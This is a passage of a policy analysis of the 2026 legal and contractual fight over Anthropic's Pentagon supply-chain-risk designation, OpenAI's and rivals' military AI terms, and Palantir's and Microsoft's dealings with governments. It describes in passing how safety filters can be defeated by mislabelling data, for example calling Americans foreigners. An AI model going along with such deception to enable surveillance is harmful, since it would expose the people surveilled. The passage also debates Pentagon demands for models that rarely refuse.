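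Anthropic won only in part. Lin rejected its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and she dismissed one claim against five agencies, including NASA, that had taken only interim steps. Her judgment could not affect the designation under the 2018 Act, so Michael was right when he wrote afterwards that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

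### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 8 April Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the 2018 Act designation while they considered the case, but agreed to hear it quickly. Contractors therefore still could not use Claude on defence contracts, MeriTalk reported, even though Lin had suspended the other measures.

The judges heard argument on 19 May. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said that if the Pentagon distrusted Claude, it could stop doing business with the company, and that Congress required it to consider less intrusive measures of this kind. Sharon Swingle, for the government, replied that the Pentagon had needed to act fast and faced a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk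 Label* reports that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", while Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Katsas, joined by Rao, held that a supplier can be a risk under the 2018 Act without any bad motive. In their view, training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough to count as manipulating its function. They wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

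The majority opinion, available through Clearinghouse, cited evidence that Claude had more than once declined tasks that government users requested, and that a dispute over its use in a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon could not rely on models "trapped in amber".

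This is a reasonable worry about future models, but it doesn't fit the dispute well. Anthropic's two red lines were contract terms, and Lin found that the company had no technical means to enforce them. Getting Anthropic to sign an "all lawful uses" clause would not have removed a danger that lay in Claude's training, and if the danger lay in the contract instead, Anthropic had not altered how Claude worked. The majority's position is easier to defend if Anthropic's refusal to sign is treated as evidence of how it would train later models, but that is a prediction about the company's intentions, and the majority had said that motives did not matter.

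The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" with Anthropic instead of examining how each major contractor used Claude. It treated any error in not giving notice at first as harmless, because the Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, considered the company's response and refused on 3 June to reverse its decision. It also held that due process allowed notice to come after the exclusion because of the need to act quickly.

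Lin had found no such urgency. She relied partly on the D.C. Circuit's own 18 August ruling on Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". She read that ruling as requiring officials to give notice first unless they show a particular need to hurry. The two courts therefore disagreed more about whether there had been an emergency than about the principle of giving notice.

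### Speech or a refused contract term

The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. In the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for safety since its founding, and that the Pentagon had still given it a contract in July 2025. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after Amodei published his essay in January, and acted only when he rejected a term it considered essential.

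The courts could read the same week differently partly because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a public criticism and the final refusal. The timing favours the D.C. Circuit's explanation, because Hegseth had threatened the designation two days before that statement and had tied the threat to the contract term. Lin's best evidence is that Michael's memo mentions the press, which would hardly have been necessary if the refusal alone had created the risk.

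Lin also required the government to prove that it would have acted even without Anthropic's speech, while the majority required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. And Lin was judging broader measures. A dispute over one contract term can explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but it poorly explains a ban covering every federal agency or an order to contractors to cut all commercial ties.

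Katsas wrote that his court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in § 3252. The two rulings are therefore compatible on the statutes, even though the courts disagree about why the government acted.

### Henderson's dissent

Henderson thought the majority had misread the 2018 Act. In her view, "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, including "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. She concluded that Congress had not meant to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. Clearinghouse's summary of the case incorrectly reports that she thought Anthropic met the definition. She would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute alone, so she did not need to decide the free speech claim.

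The text partly supports each side. Congress replaced "an adversary" with "any person", which makes it hard to argue that the 2018 Act covers only foreign enemies. But it kept the verbs that describe hostile acts, and Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress's words show it had different threats in mind from those the majority identified using a dictionary.

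Henderson's reading also keeps the definition from becoming too broad. Every software developer decides what its product will and won't do, so if an openly stated restriction counts as manipulation, a very large number of suppliers could meet the definition. The main limits on the power would then be the requirements of necessity and "less intrusive measures," which the majority did not apply strictly.

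### The argument for the government

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Fifteen supported Anthropic, including one from employees of OpenAI and Google, though the number of briefs is weak evidence of who was right. Responding to Lin's judgment in August, Thayer agreed with her that "national security cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review".

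His objection, that Anthropic's limits created operational uncertainty, would justify ending the contract. To justify the designation, the government must explain why ending the contract would not have been enough. It told Lin that even if the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, a contractor could build the model into something else that the Pentagon buys.

Lin answered that Michael's memo had not mentioned this problem and that ordinary procurement rules seemed to deal with it. Those rules forbid contractors to give subcontracts worth more than $45,000 to companies that the government has suspended or debarred. However, they exempt commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include the ordinary version of Claude, so they may not have solved the problem. The government could perhaps have solved it by writing "no Claude" into the relevant contracts, without calling Anthropic a security risk.

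### What the next supplier can expect

Suppose another AI company now has to decide whether to keep a red line that the Pentagon wants removed. Let R be what the red line is worth to the company, V the value of its Pentagon contract, D the other revenue it would lose if the Pentagon designated it a risk, and p the probability that the Pentagon would do so and win in court. The company should refuse if

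R > V + pD.

With invented figures of 100 for V and 500 for D, the two readings of the law give very different answers.

| Reading of the law | Chance of a lasting designation (p) | The company refuses if R is above |
|---|---|---|
| An open refusal is not a supply-chain risk (Lin on § 3252, Henderson on § 4713) | 0 | 100 |
| An open refusal can be a supply-chain risk (D.C. Circuit majority on § 4713) | 0.8 | 500 |

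On the first reading, a company that refuses the Pentagon's terms risks only the contract. A rival may still accept those terms, but that is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma between labs. On the majority's reading, the state can also penalize the company for refusing. The Pentagon may never have to impose the penalty, because a company that expects to lose 500 by refusing will usually sign.

Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The majority's reading may also affect companies that agree. Frontier labs generally train their models to refuse some requests, so a lab could accept "any lawful use" and still give the Pentagon grounds for a designation if its model refused a lawful task. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which backed Anthropic in court, complains in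 *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors with more uncertainty.

The losses in D can also be larger than the law requires. The exclusion applies to the Pentagon's supply chain, but *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Blank Rome, suggests that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Stopping may be cheaper for a contractor than proving that it never uses Claude in its military work. Even a favourable reading of the law doesn't fully protect a supplier, because customers can leave before a judge rules. Hegseth's order had stood for 27 days when Lin suspended it, 17 days after Anthropic sued. Her final judgment came five months after the suspension.

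The majority's reading also gives suppliers less reason to be open about their limits. On Henderson's view, only deception counts, so a supplier protects itself by stating its limits plainly. If motive and candour are irrelevant, a company may prefer to keep its limits vague or avoid military customers. Avoiding them might not be enough, however, because the Act applies to "any person" whose technology could reach the Pentagon through a contractor.

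The majority's reading still leaves some limits on government pressure. The Secretary must make written findings and hear the supplier's response, even if only after acting. The government has conceded that no statute lets it forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with a company it has excluded. It also may not punish advocacy as such, so a lab that signs the Pentagon's terms and campaigns for stricter AI laws should be safe under either court's ruling. But the majority's reading does not protect a supplier that refuses the government's terms, and refusal is the only real leverage a supplier has in a negotiation.

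### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. These cases show that the court is willing to overturn such rulings, but they are weak evidence for the prediction without a count of the requests it turned down.

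Bot Mutiny cites a WIRED report that both the California and Washington rulings could face years of appeals. Only the D.C. Circuit can review a designation under the 2018 Act, so in the meantime a lab negotiating with the Pentagon has to plan on the majority's reading.

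## OpenAI and the other companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms

On 23 February 2026, four days before the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, OpenAI was "not close to getting a deal" for classified work, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). The Pentagon had just revived the talks "with a new sense of urgency" because it might soon need a replacement for Claude. OpenAI signed on 27 February, and chief executive Sam Altman announced the agreement within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. He had publicly backed Anthropic for standing firm earlier that day, according to *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026).

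OpenAI said it signed because the military needs strong AI models and because it wanted to "de-escalate things" between the Pentagon and the labs. It also said it had kept Anthropic's two red lines, added a third, and made all of them easier to enforce. Altman later admitted that the deal was rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

### What OpenAI published

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI published excerpts from the contract, which begin by allowing the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes".

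Under the contract, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The contract also cites the 25 January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which requires rigorous testing before the Pentagon deploys AI in such weapons. Any handling of private information will comply with the Fourth Amendment and a list of intelligence laws and orders. The contract also rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities".

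OpenAI also described three practical safeguards. It would run its models only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as drones. It would keep "full discretion" over its safety stack (the classifiers, filters and monitoring that run around a deployed model). OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would work alongside the government.

On 2 March, after three days of criticism, OpenAI announced an amendment. One new clause bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, again "consistent with applicable laws". Under a second, the Pentagon understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI added that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement, but neither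 published clause contains that promise.

### A ban, a reference to the law and a filter

Suppose the Pentagon buys the browsing and shopping records of ten million Americans and asks a model to list the people most likely to join an anti-war protest. Current law lets agencies buy such data and analyse it with AI, so the Pentagon could regard the request as lawful.

If the contract bans mass domestic surveillance, a government request for it breaches the contract even if no law forbids it. The company can then object or terminate, if it finds out. If the contract only refers to existing law, a government that reads the law broadly enough to allow the surveillance commits no breach. A technical filter can block the request before anyone argues about the contract, but it has to detect the request's purpose, and the company must be free to keep it on.

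The sentence on weapons in OpenAI's contract refers to existing rules and restricts use only where policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the government has called "appropriate" a flexible term, so the restriction may rule out very little. In response to the concern that the Pentagon could loosen its policy, OpenAI says the contract fixes laws and policies "as they exist today". The sentence on testing cites a dated version of the directive, but the one on human control has no date.

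Astral Codex Ten's guest post *All Lawful Use* argues that courts would not normally read the contract as OpenAI does. Its anonymous writers are not lawyers, but they consulted an expert in national security law. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) is more cautious. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thinks outsiders cannot assess how the freeze would work without seeing the full agreement.

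OpenAI's stated red line on weapons is broader than the contract clause it published. In July it again listed "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among its contractual restrictions, without the published clause's condition about law and policy. Either an unpublished part of the contract goes further, or OpenAI is overstating what the contract prohibits.

OpenAI's part in the Pentagon's drone swarm contest, from which Google withdrew, shows how much depends on what "direct" means. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models would turn a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions. OpenAI says this is consistent with its usage policy, presumably because a person gives the order.

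The March amendment comes closer to a real ban, because it covers purchased data that current law lets agencies analyse. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, welcomed it as a new restriction, then described how a hostile government lawyer might get round it (thezvi, 2026, *A Tale of Three Contracts*). The lawyer could argue that "surveillance" is a technical term in intelligence law that means roughly the interception of communications and doesn't cover searches of records the government has bought. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest continuing activity, so a single search for everyone in Tulsa who had a Samsung phone near a certain street on a certain day might be neither.

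Tillipman sees a similar gap in the word "intentionally". If the contract doesn't define domestic surveillance, the Pentagon could say that information about Americans was a by-product of another task. Carson accepts that the clause would be an improvement if both sides applied it in good faith. In the protest example, an official acting in good faith would probably refuse the request, while Carson's hostile lawyer would call it a one-off analysis of purchased data.

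### How much the safety stack can do

Since the published wording leaves these gaps, OpenAI's claim to better enforcement rests largely on its safety stack, and here it has a reasonable case. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could neither read the Pentagon's prompts nor change a model after delivery, whereas OpenAI says it can run and update its own classifiers to check that nobody crosses its red lines. The blogger thezvi disputes the contrast, saying that Claude Gov had classifiers too and that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. thezvi may be right about the classifiers, since filters can run without their developer's involvement, but the claim about monitoring conflicts with Lin's findings.

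Running the model only in the cloud is a weaker protection than OpenAI suggests. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself, but Astral Codex Ten points out that an AI in the cloud could steer a drone over a data link, as human pilots already do. Cloud systems are at least easier to cut off if something goes wrong.

Tillipman raises the harder question of which prevails if the safety stack blocks something that the "all lawful purposes" clause allows. According to *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026), Altman told staff on the day of the deal that the government would not force a model to do a task it had refused, but OpenAI has not published a clause to that effect. In his January memo, Hegseth asks for models free from constraints on lawful use, and those constraints could easily include filters. According to thezvi, Anthropic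 and the Pentagon fought so hard over the wording because they believed an "all lawful use" clause would make it illegal to design filters that refuse lawful requests.

The Pentagon appears to have wanted AI that refuses fewer requests, according to contract papers that the news site The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that an update to OpenAI's 2025 contract called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document indicates that both sides agreed to the update on 6 February, three weeks before the classified deal was announced.

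OpenAI says the text was an early draft, and that the Pentagon removed the phrase when OpenAI objected. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received is marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, but retracted that hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. It remains unclear whether this version was signed, but even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon tried to limit refusals by contract.

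Since the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, a filter that blocked lawful requests might also give the Pentagon grounds to designate OpenAI a supply-chain risk. This danger grows as the filter, OpenAI's main safeguard, gets better at blocking lawful uses the company opposes.

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke it. Tillipman doubts this would help much, because termination comes after the misuse and withdraws the whole service. She also suspects that these deals are "other transaction" agreements, which are outside the main federal procurement rules. Under such agreements, a company has only the dispute procedures it negotiated.

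### Amodei's charge and OpenAI's answer

Dario Amodei attacked the agreement in a 1,600-word memo to Anthropic's staff, which leaked on 4 March. He called safeguards like OpenAI's "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. He argued that a model lacks information about whether a person is supervising it, whether the data it is given belongs to Americans, and how the customer obtained that data. He added that a user can often defeat a filter by "just misinforming the model about the data it is analyzing". In the protest example, an analyst might label the ten million people as foreigners.

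OpenAI had already given its main answer, that several layers of protection work better than a usage policy alone. For instance, staff with security clearances might notice mislabelled data that a classifier missed. That depends on how much the Pentagon lets them see, and the expert Astral Codex Ten consulted was very sceptical that they would have a meaningful role in sensitive work. Altman's response was indirect and was about Anthropic's conduct. He said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power.

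Amodei's percentages were a guess. On the day his memo leaked, Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's national security policy, said that the safeguards were "still being negotiated", with three months set aside to settle technical and other details. Amodei soon apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*). His technical objection is still serious, because it applies to any filter that receives only what the customer gives it.

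The memo also raises the question of why the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI what it had refused Anthropic. Amodei wrote that near the end of the talks, the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". A few days later, the Pentagon agreed to an OpenAI clause that covers commercially acquired data.

The difference in wording may explain this, because it gave the Pentagon a practical reason to prefer OpenAI's clause. Anthropic wanted to restrict "analysis", while OpenAI's clause restricts "tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", and Carson's hostile lawyer gets round it by calling a search "analysis". Personal reasons may have mattered too. An OpenAI official told staff that Amodei had offended the Pentagon's leaders with his blog posts, and Amodei blamed Anthropic's failure to praise or donate to Trump.

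### The three sets of terms

| | Anthropic's terms, which the Pentagon rejected | OpenAI's published terms from 2 March | Google's reported terms from April |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Two uses prohibited, most other restrictions dropped | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" | The Pentagon "should not" use the AI for mass surveillance |
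| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or policy requires human control | The Pentagon "should not" use the AI for these without appropriate human oversight |
| Control after delivery | Anthropic could not see prompts or change the model | OpenAI says it controls its safety stack | Google adjusts filters when the government asks |

OpenAI's claim to have made its limits more enforceable is plausible, though untested in public. Its claim to have kept the same red lines is much less convincing, because its published text prohibits less than Anthropic wanted. Google's reported terms are weaker than OpenAI's in both wording and technical control.

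### From one supplier to eight

Musk's xAI accepted "all lawful use" before OpenAI or Google did, and by 23 February it had signed an agreement to put Grok on classified systems. Axios reported that it was unclear whether Grok could fully replace Claude. But officials could now insist that OpenAI and Google meet the same standard as xAI.

At a staff meeting in early March, Altman said he expected at least one rival, which he assumed would be xAI, to tell the government "We'll do whatever you want". He hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough to keep the Pentagon interested "even if our safety stack annoys them". Altman was guessing about a competitor, so his remarks aren't evidence of what xAI's contract contains. But they suggest he thought OpenAI could keep its safeguards only while it had a better product.

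On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia. Oracle joined a few hours later. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says that all eight will provide their technology for "lawful operational use" on networks that handle secret and more highly classified data. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still finalising their contracts (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026).

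Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Not all eight companies offered a replacement for Claude, however. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies, and Reflection had not publicly released a model by July. He also said the new suppliers included open-source ones. The Pentagon could run an open-source model on its own servers without the developer's filters, leaving the developer little control over how the military used it.

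### Staff, users and Congress

OpenAI tried to turn its terms into a standard by asking the Pentagon to offer them to every lab. It also told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation, and LaRossa said OpenAI was working to have it removed. OpenAI had taken business from Anthropic while arguing that the government should not punish the company.

Nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their leaders to refuse the two uses that Anthropic had refused. On 9 March, 37 engineers and researchers from the two companies asked to file a court brief supporting Anthropic. They called Anthropic's risk designation "an improper and arbitrary use of power", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Google workers back Anthropic's US challenge to risk designation* (2026).

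Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the deal. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got" (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who stayed, said publicly that the original contract had left "legitimate questions unanswered", TechRadar reported. He thought the amendment addressed them, but said the public should not have to rely on trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies.

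Users reacted quickly too. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) cites an estimate by the app data company Sensor Tower that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from 27 to 28 February. Claude's US downloads rose 37% on 27 February and another 51% the next day. On 2 March they exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time.

These are estimates of daily changes, and a large percentage change can come from a small number of users. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell 13% on 28 February and a further 5% on 1 March, but were still only 2% below the previous week's level. The protest embarrassed OpenAI and helped Anthropic, but the figures end on 3 March and don't show that it did ChatGPT lasting damage.

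Tillipman attributes the March contract amendment to public backlash, including the open letter and the user boycott, rather than to any formal legal review. She considers this a poor way to make rules for military surveillance, with a chief executive announcing contract terms on social media. But within days the Pentagon accepted a restriction on purchased data that OpenAI had failed to include in the original deal.

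Congress had less effect. On 6 July Senator Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth that the Pentagon had given Congress no details beyond the standard of lawful operational use, and asked him for the full text of all eight agreements by 20 July. She also asked whether the companies had identical terms, whether the Pentagon had offered any of them something it had not offered Anthropic, and whether the contracts allowed "incidental" surveillance. She cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its reservations.

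A single senator cannot compel the Pentagon to answer such questions. In September, a lawsuit by The Intercept produced more than 400 pages on the four labs' contracts, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that only OpenAI's documents covered work on classified networks, and that The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent documents.

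### Lower limits or a common minimum

By May 2026, every new AI supplier to the Pentagon had accepted the same general rule, that the Pentagon may use its models for whatever the law allows. This adds little as a minimum standard, because the law binds the Pentagon whether or not a contract mentions it. It is also a lower standard than the one in place at the start of the year, when the only frontier model on classified networks came with two prohibitions that applied even to lawful uses.

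OpenAI's additional protections do not appear to have become a higher common standard. The best available test is Google's April agreement, whose reported terms include neither OpenAI's control over filters nor its clause on purchased data. The Pentagon may have refused to offer these protections, or Google, which had already dropped its own prohibitions, may never have asked for them. The Pentagon also had less need to compromise in late April, when it had agreements with both xAI and OpenAI, than in early March, when it was using a model it had just banned to fight a war.

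The Pentagon demanded the clause first and threatened a supplier that refused it, so competition doesn't explain everything. Still, rivals made the demand much easier to enforce. OpenAI can fairly argue that if it had refused too, the work might have gone to xAI with fewer safeguards. But any lab that expects a rival to sign can make the same argument, and if every lab acts on it, none keeps its limits.

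The labs might have resisted the Pentagon more effectively by agreeing on common terms. But according to thezvi, OpenAI believed that antitrust law prevented it from even consulting Anthropic about terms, so each lab had to negotiate without knowing what the other had been offered. OpenAI could only ask the Pentagon to give every lab the same deal, though the Pentagon benefited from negotiating with them separately.

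## Palantir and Microsoft: when a firm can afford to refuse a government

The labs that negotiated with the Pentagon in early 2026 all earned most of their money from other customers. Palantir, which took over Project Maven when Google left, gets about half of its revenue from governments. It mainly connects its customers' data to AI models that other companies make. Microsoft also sells to many governments, but Israel's is a very small customer for a company its size. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some of its services to an Israeli military intelligence unit.

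### How far Palantir depends on Washington

Palantir began in 2003 by writing software for American counterterrorism. Governments supplied 54% of its $4.5 billion in revenue in 2025, according to its annual report (*Form 10-K*). By the third quarter of 2026 their share had fallen to 49.5%, based on 金融界's *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on the results that gives commercial revenue of $1.168 billion out of a total of $2.313 billion.

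Palantir's US commercial sales overtook its sales to the US government for the first time that quarter, as Dina (2026) reported in *Palantir’s US commercial revenue tops government for the first time*. But Washington's share of the company's total revenue was the same as a year earlier, so the figures don't show growing independence from the US government. Commercial customers paid $984 million of the $1.937 billion that Palantir earned in the United States, so the government paid about $953 million, or 41% of total revenue. US government revenue grew by 96% over the year, according to a transcript of the earnings call from Forecaster, and total revenue grew at the same rate. The share from all governments combined fell because sales to other governments grew more slowly.

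Palantir's largest contracts are military. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported a $10 billion contract with the US Army, and Fortune (2026) reported one with the US Navy worth up to $448 million. On the November 2026 call, executives described Maven as their "foundational work" for the government and said the Army had ordered eight TITAN systems, ground stations for intelligence and targeting. In 2025 Palantir also won a contract to develop surveillance systems for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), according to a news report reposted by LexisNexis.

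Palantir warns investors that many of its customers can end their contracts at any time. It also says a large part of its costs is fixed in the short term, so a sudden loss of government revenue would come almost entirely out of its profits.

### Principles that suit the customer

Palantir's annual report lists four principles on privacy and civil liberties. The company promises to design privacy into its systems, to leave room for human judgement in decisions that affect individual rights, and to make oversight possible. It also accepts that some decisions are too complex or significant to automate. When it cannot find a responsible solution, it says, "we turn the opportunity down".

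Palantir carries out most of this through tools that the customer controls. Its software can restrict each analyst to the records needed for a task, log what the analyst does with them and delete data on schedule. One European customer uses it to make analysts justify their access to sensitive data, as the rules it works under require. The tools help an agency follow its own rules but add none of Palantir's. An agency with broad legal surveillance powers could use the software broadly without violating Palantir's principles on access and oversight. Anthropic's prohibition on mass surveillance, by contrast, applied even where such surveillance was legal.

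A good argument for Palantir's approach is that an audit log may let an inspector discover misuse afterwards, whereas Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon kept to its terms. But the inspector usually works for the agency using the software, so the protection depends on that agency's willingness to police itself. Palantir tells investors that it "cannot guarantee" that customers will use its platforms consistently with its values.

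Of Palantir's promises, the one to turn down unsuitable projects is the most likely to lose it a government contract. After listing the company's principles, the annual report gives five examples of software that protects data, but none of a project Palantir refused. This is weak evidence that Palantir has never refused one, because companies often decline work privately.

Palantir openly refuses to sell to the Chinese Communist Party or host its platforms in China, and it acknowledges that this may limit its growth. It also avoids other governments whose actions conflict with its mission "to support Western liberal democracy and its strategic allies". These refusals do not put Palantir in conflict with the US government. They probably help the relationship, since an American intelligence contractor that also worked for the Chinese government would find it hard to keep the US government's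 trust.

Palantir's leaders speak in the same terms. The Stack quotes Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer, as saying that "we are at war with China". Fortune (2026) reports on a manifesto drawn from a book that Alex Karp, the chief executive, wrote with a co-author. The manifesto says that Silicon Valley has forgotten how much it owes to its partnership with the state. It also suggests that the United States should consider moving away from an all-volunteer military, so that everyone shares the risk of war.

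Palantir's leaders may well hold these views sincerely. They founded the company to work for intelligence agencies, and people who objected to such work had little reason to join or invest. But a company in this position would have a commercial reason to adopt similar principles even if its leaders believed in none of them. It is therefore hard to tell from the scarcity of public disputes between Palantir and Washington whether the company's principles would survive one.

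### Pressure over immigration work

Palantir's immigration work drew more criticism in early 2026. Two US citizens died in separate shootings that January, and Americans turned strongly against ICE's tactics. After French lawmakers and others objected, Capgemini, a French technology company, said it would sell a small American unit that had a contract with ICE. On 4 February the New York City Comptroller's *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment* (2026) asked the independent members of Palantir's board to commission an outside review of the company's work for ICE and the rest of the Department of Homeland Security.

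Capgemini and Palantir faced similar criticism, but Palantir had much more at stake. Capgemini could satisfy its critics, who included politicians in its home country, by selling a small unit. Palantir was working for its home government and had just reported quarterly US government revenue of $570 million, up 66% from a year earlier.

Palantir also warns in its annual report that "being perceived as yielding to activism" could damage its relations with governments whose views differ from the activists'. So even if protesters persuaded its managers to drop a small contract, the company might worry about how its other government customers would react. The Pentagon's lingering distrust of Google after Maven suggests that this worry is realistic.

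Although Palantir depends on one customer, it is making its own suppliers easier to replace. On its November call, transcribed in 6ix's *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the company promoted "sovereign AI", in which customers adapt open models to their own data. It said that L3Harris, a defence contractor, had needed less than 48 hours to adapt open models that outperformed its previous frontier model, at 95% lower cost. These were preliminary results that Palantir chose to advertise. If others can repeat them, a government will be able to replace a lab that refuses its terms much more easily, and the lab will have less leverage.

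### What Microsoft switched off

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's elite military intelligence unit, was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The Guardian had investigated with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, according to Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025). According to Amnesty International's summary of the findings, the system collected millions of civilian calls from Gaza and the West Bank and let the unit replay and analyse them.

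Microsoft had said a few months earlier that it had found "no evidence to date" that the Israeli military had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. AFSC, a Quaker organisation that campaigned on the issue, quotes that statement in *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians*. On 15 August Microsoft opened a review of the new allegations. It pointed out that its standard terms of service prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

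Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff the result on 25 September in a message published as *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. The company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including that the Israeli defence ministry used AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands. It therefore disabled certain subscriptions and their cloud storage and AI tools.

Microsoft reached this conclusion without looking at the stored data. Smith wrote that, to respect customers' privacy, the company does not open their content in such investigations, so reviewers relied on Microsoft's own accounts, documents and messages. He thanked the Guardian because its sources knew things that Microsoft could not find out. A supplier in this position can enforce its terms only after someone else exposes the customer. That may never happen on the Pentagon's classified networks, where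 journalists have fewer sources and the supplier often has even less access.

Microsoft kept the right to judge whether a customer had broken its terms. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause is meant to take that right away. Smith told employees that Microsoft was "not a government or a country" but a company that decides what to sell. Pentagon officials would object that such a vendor could withdraw a tool in the middle of an operation. Microsoft did this to Israel, although seven weeks passed between the newspaper report and the cut-off.

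Those weeks gave Unit 8200 time to move the data out of the Netherlands, which it appears to have done within days of publication, according to Guardian reporting reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment, so it is unclear where the recordings went. If the sources were right, Microsoft's refusal did not end the surveillance.

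Most of the relationship also continued. Smith said the decision did not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel, and the company confirmed it supplied the defence ministry with other products. The protest group No Azure for Apartheid, quoted in techyes' *Microsoft block israeli military cloud ai services palestine protests*, complained that the "vast majority" of the military contract remained in place. Protesters wanted a full break, but Microsoft had only enforced a term against one unit.

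### Journalists, staff and the later inquiry

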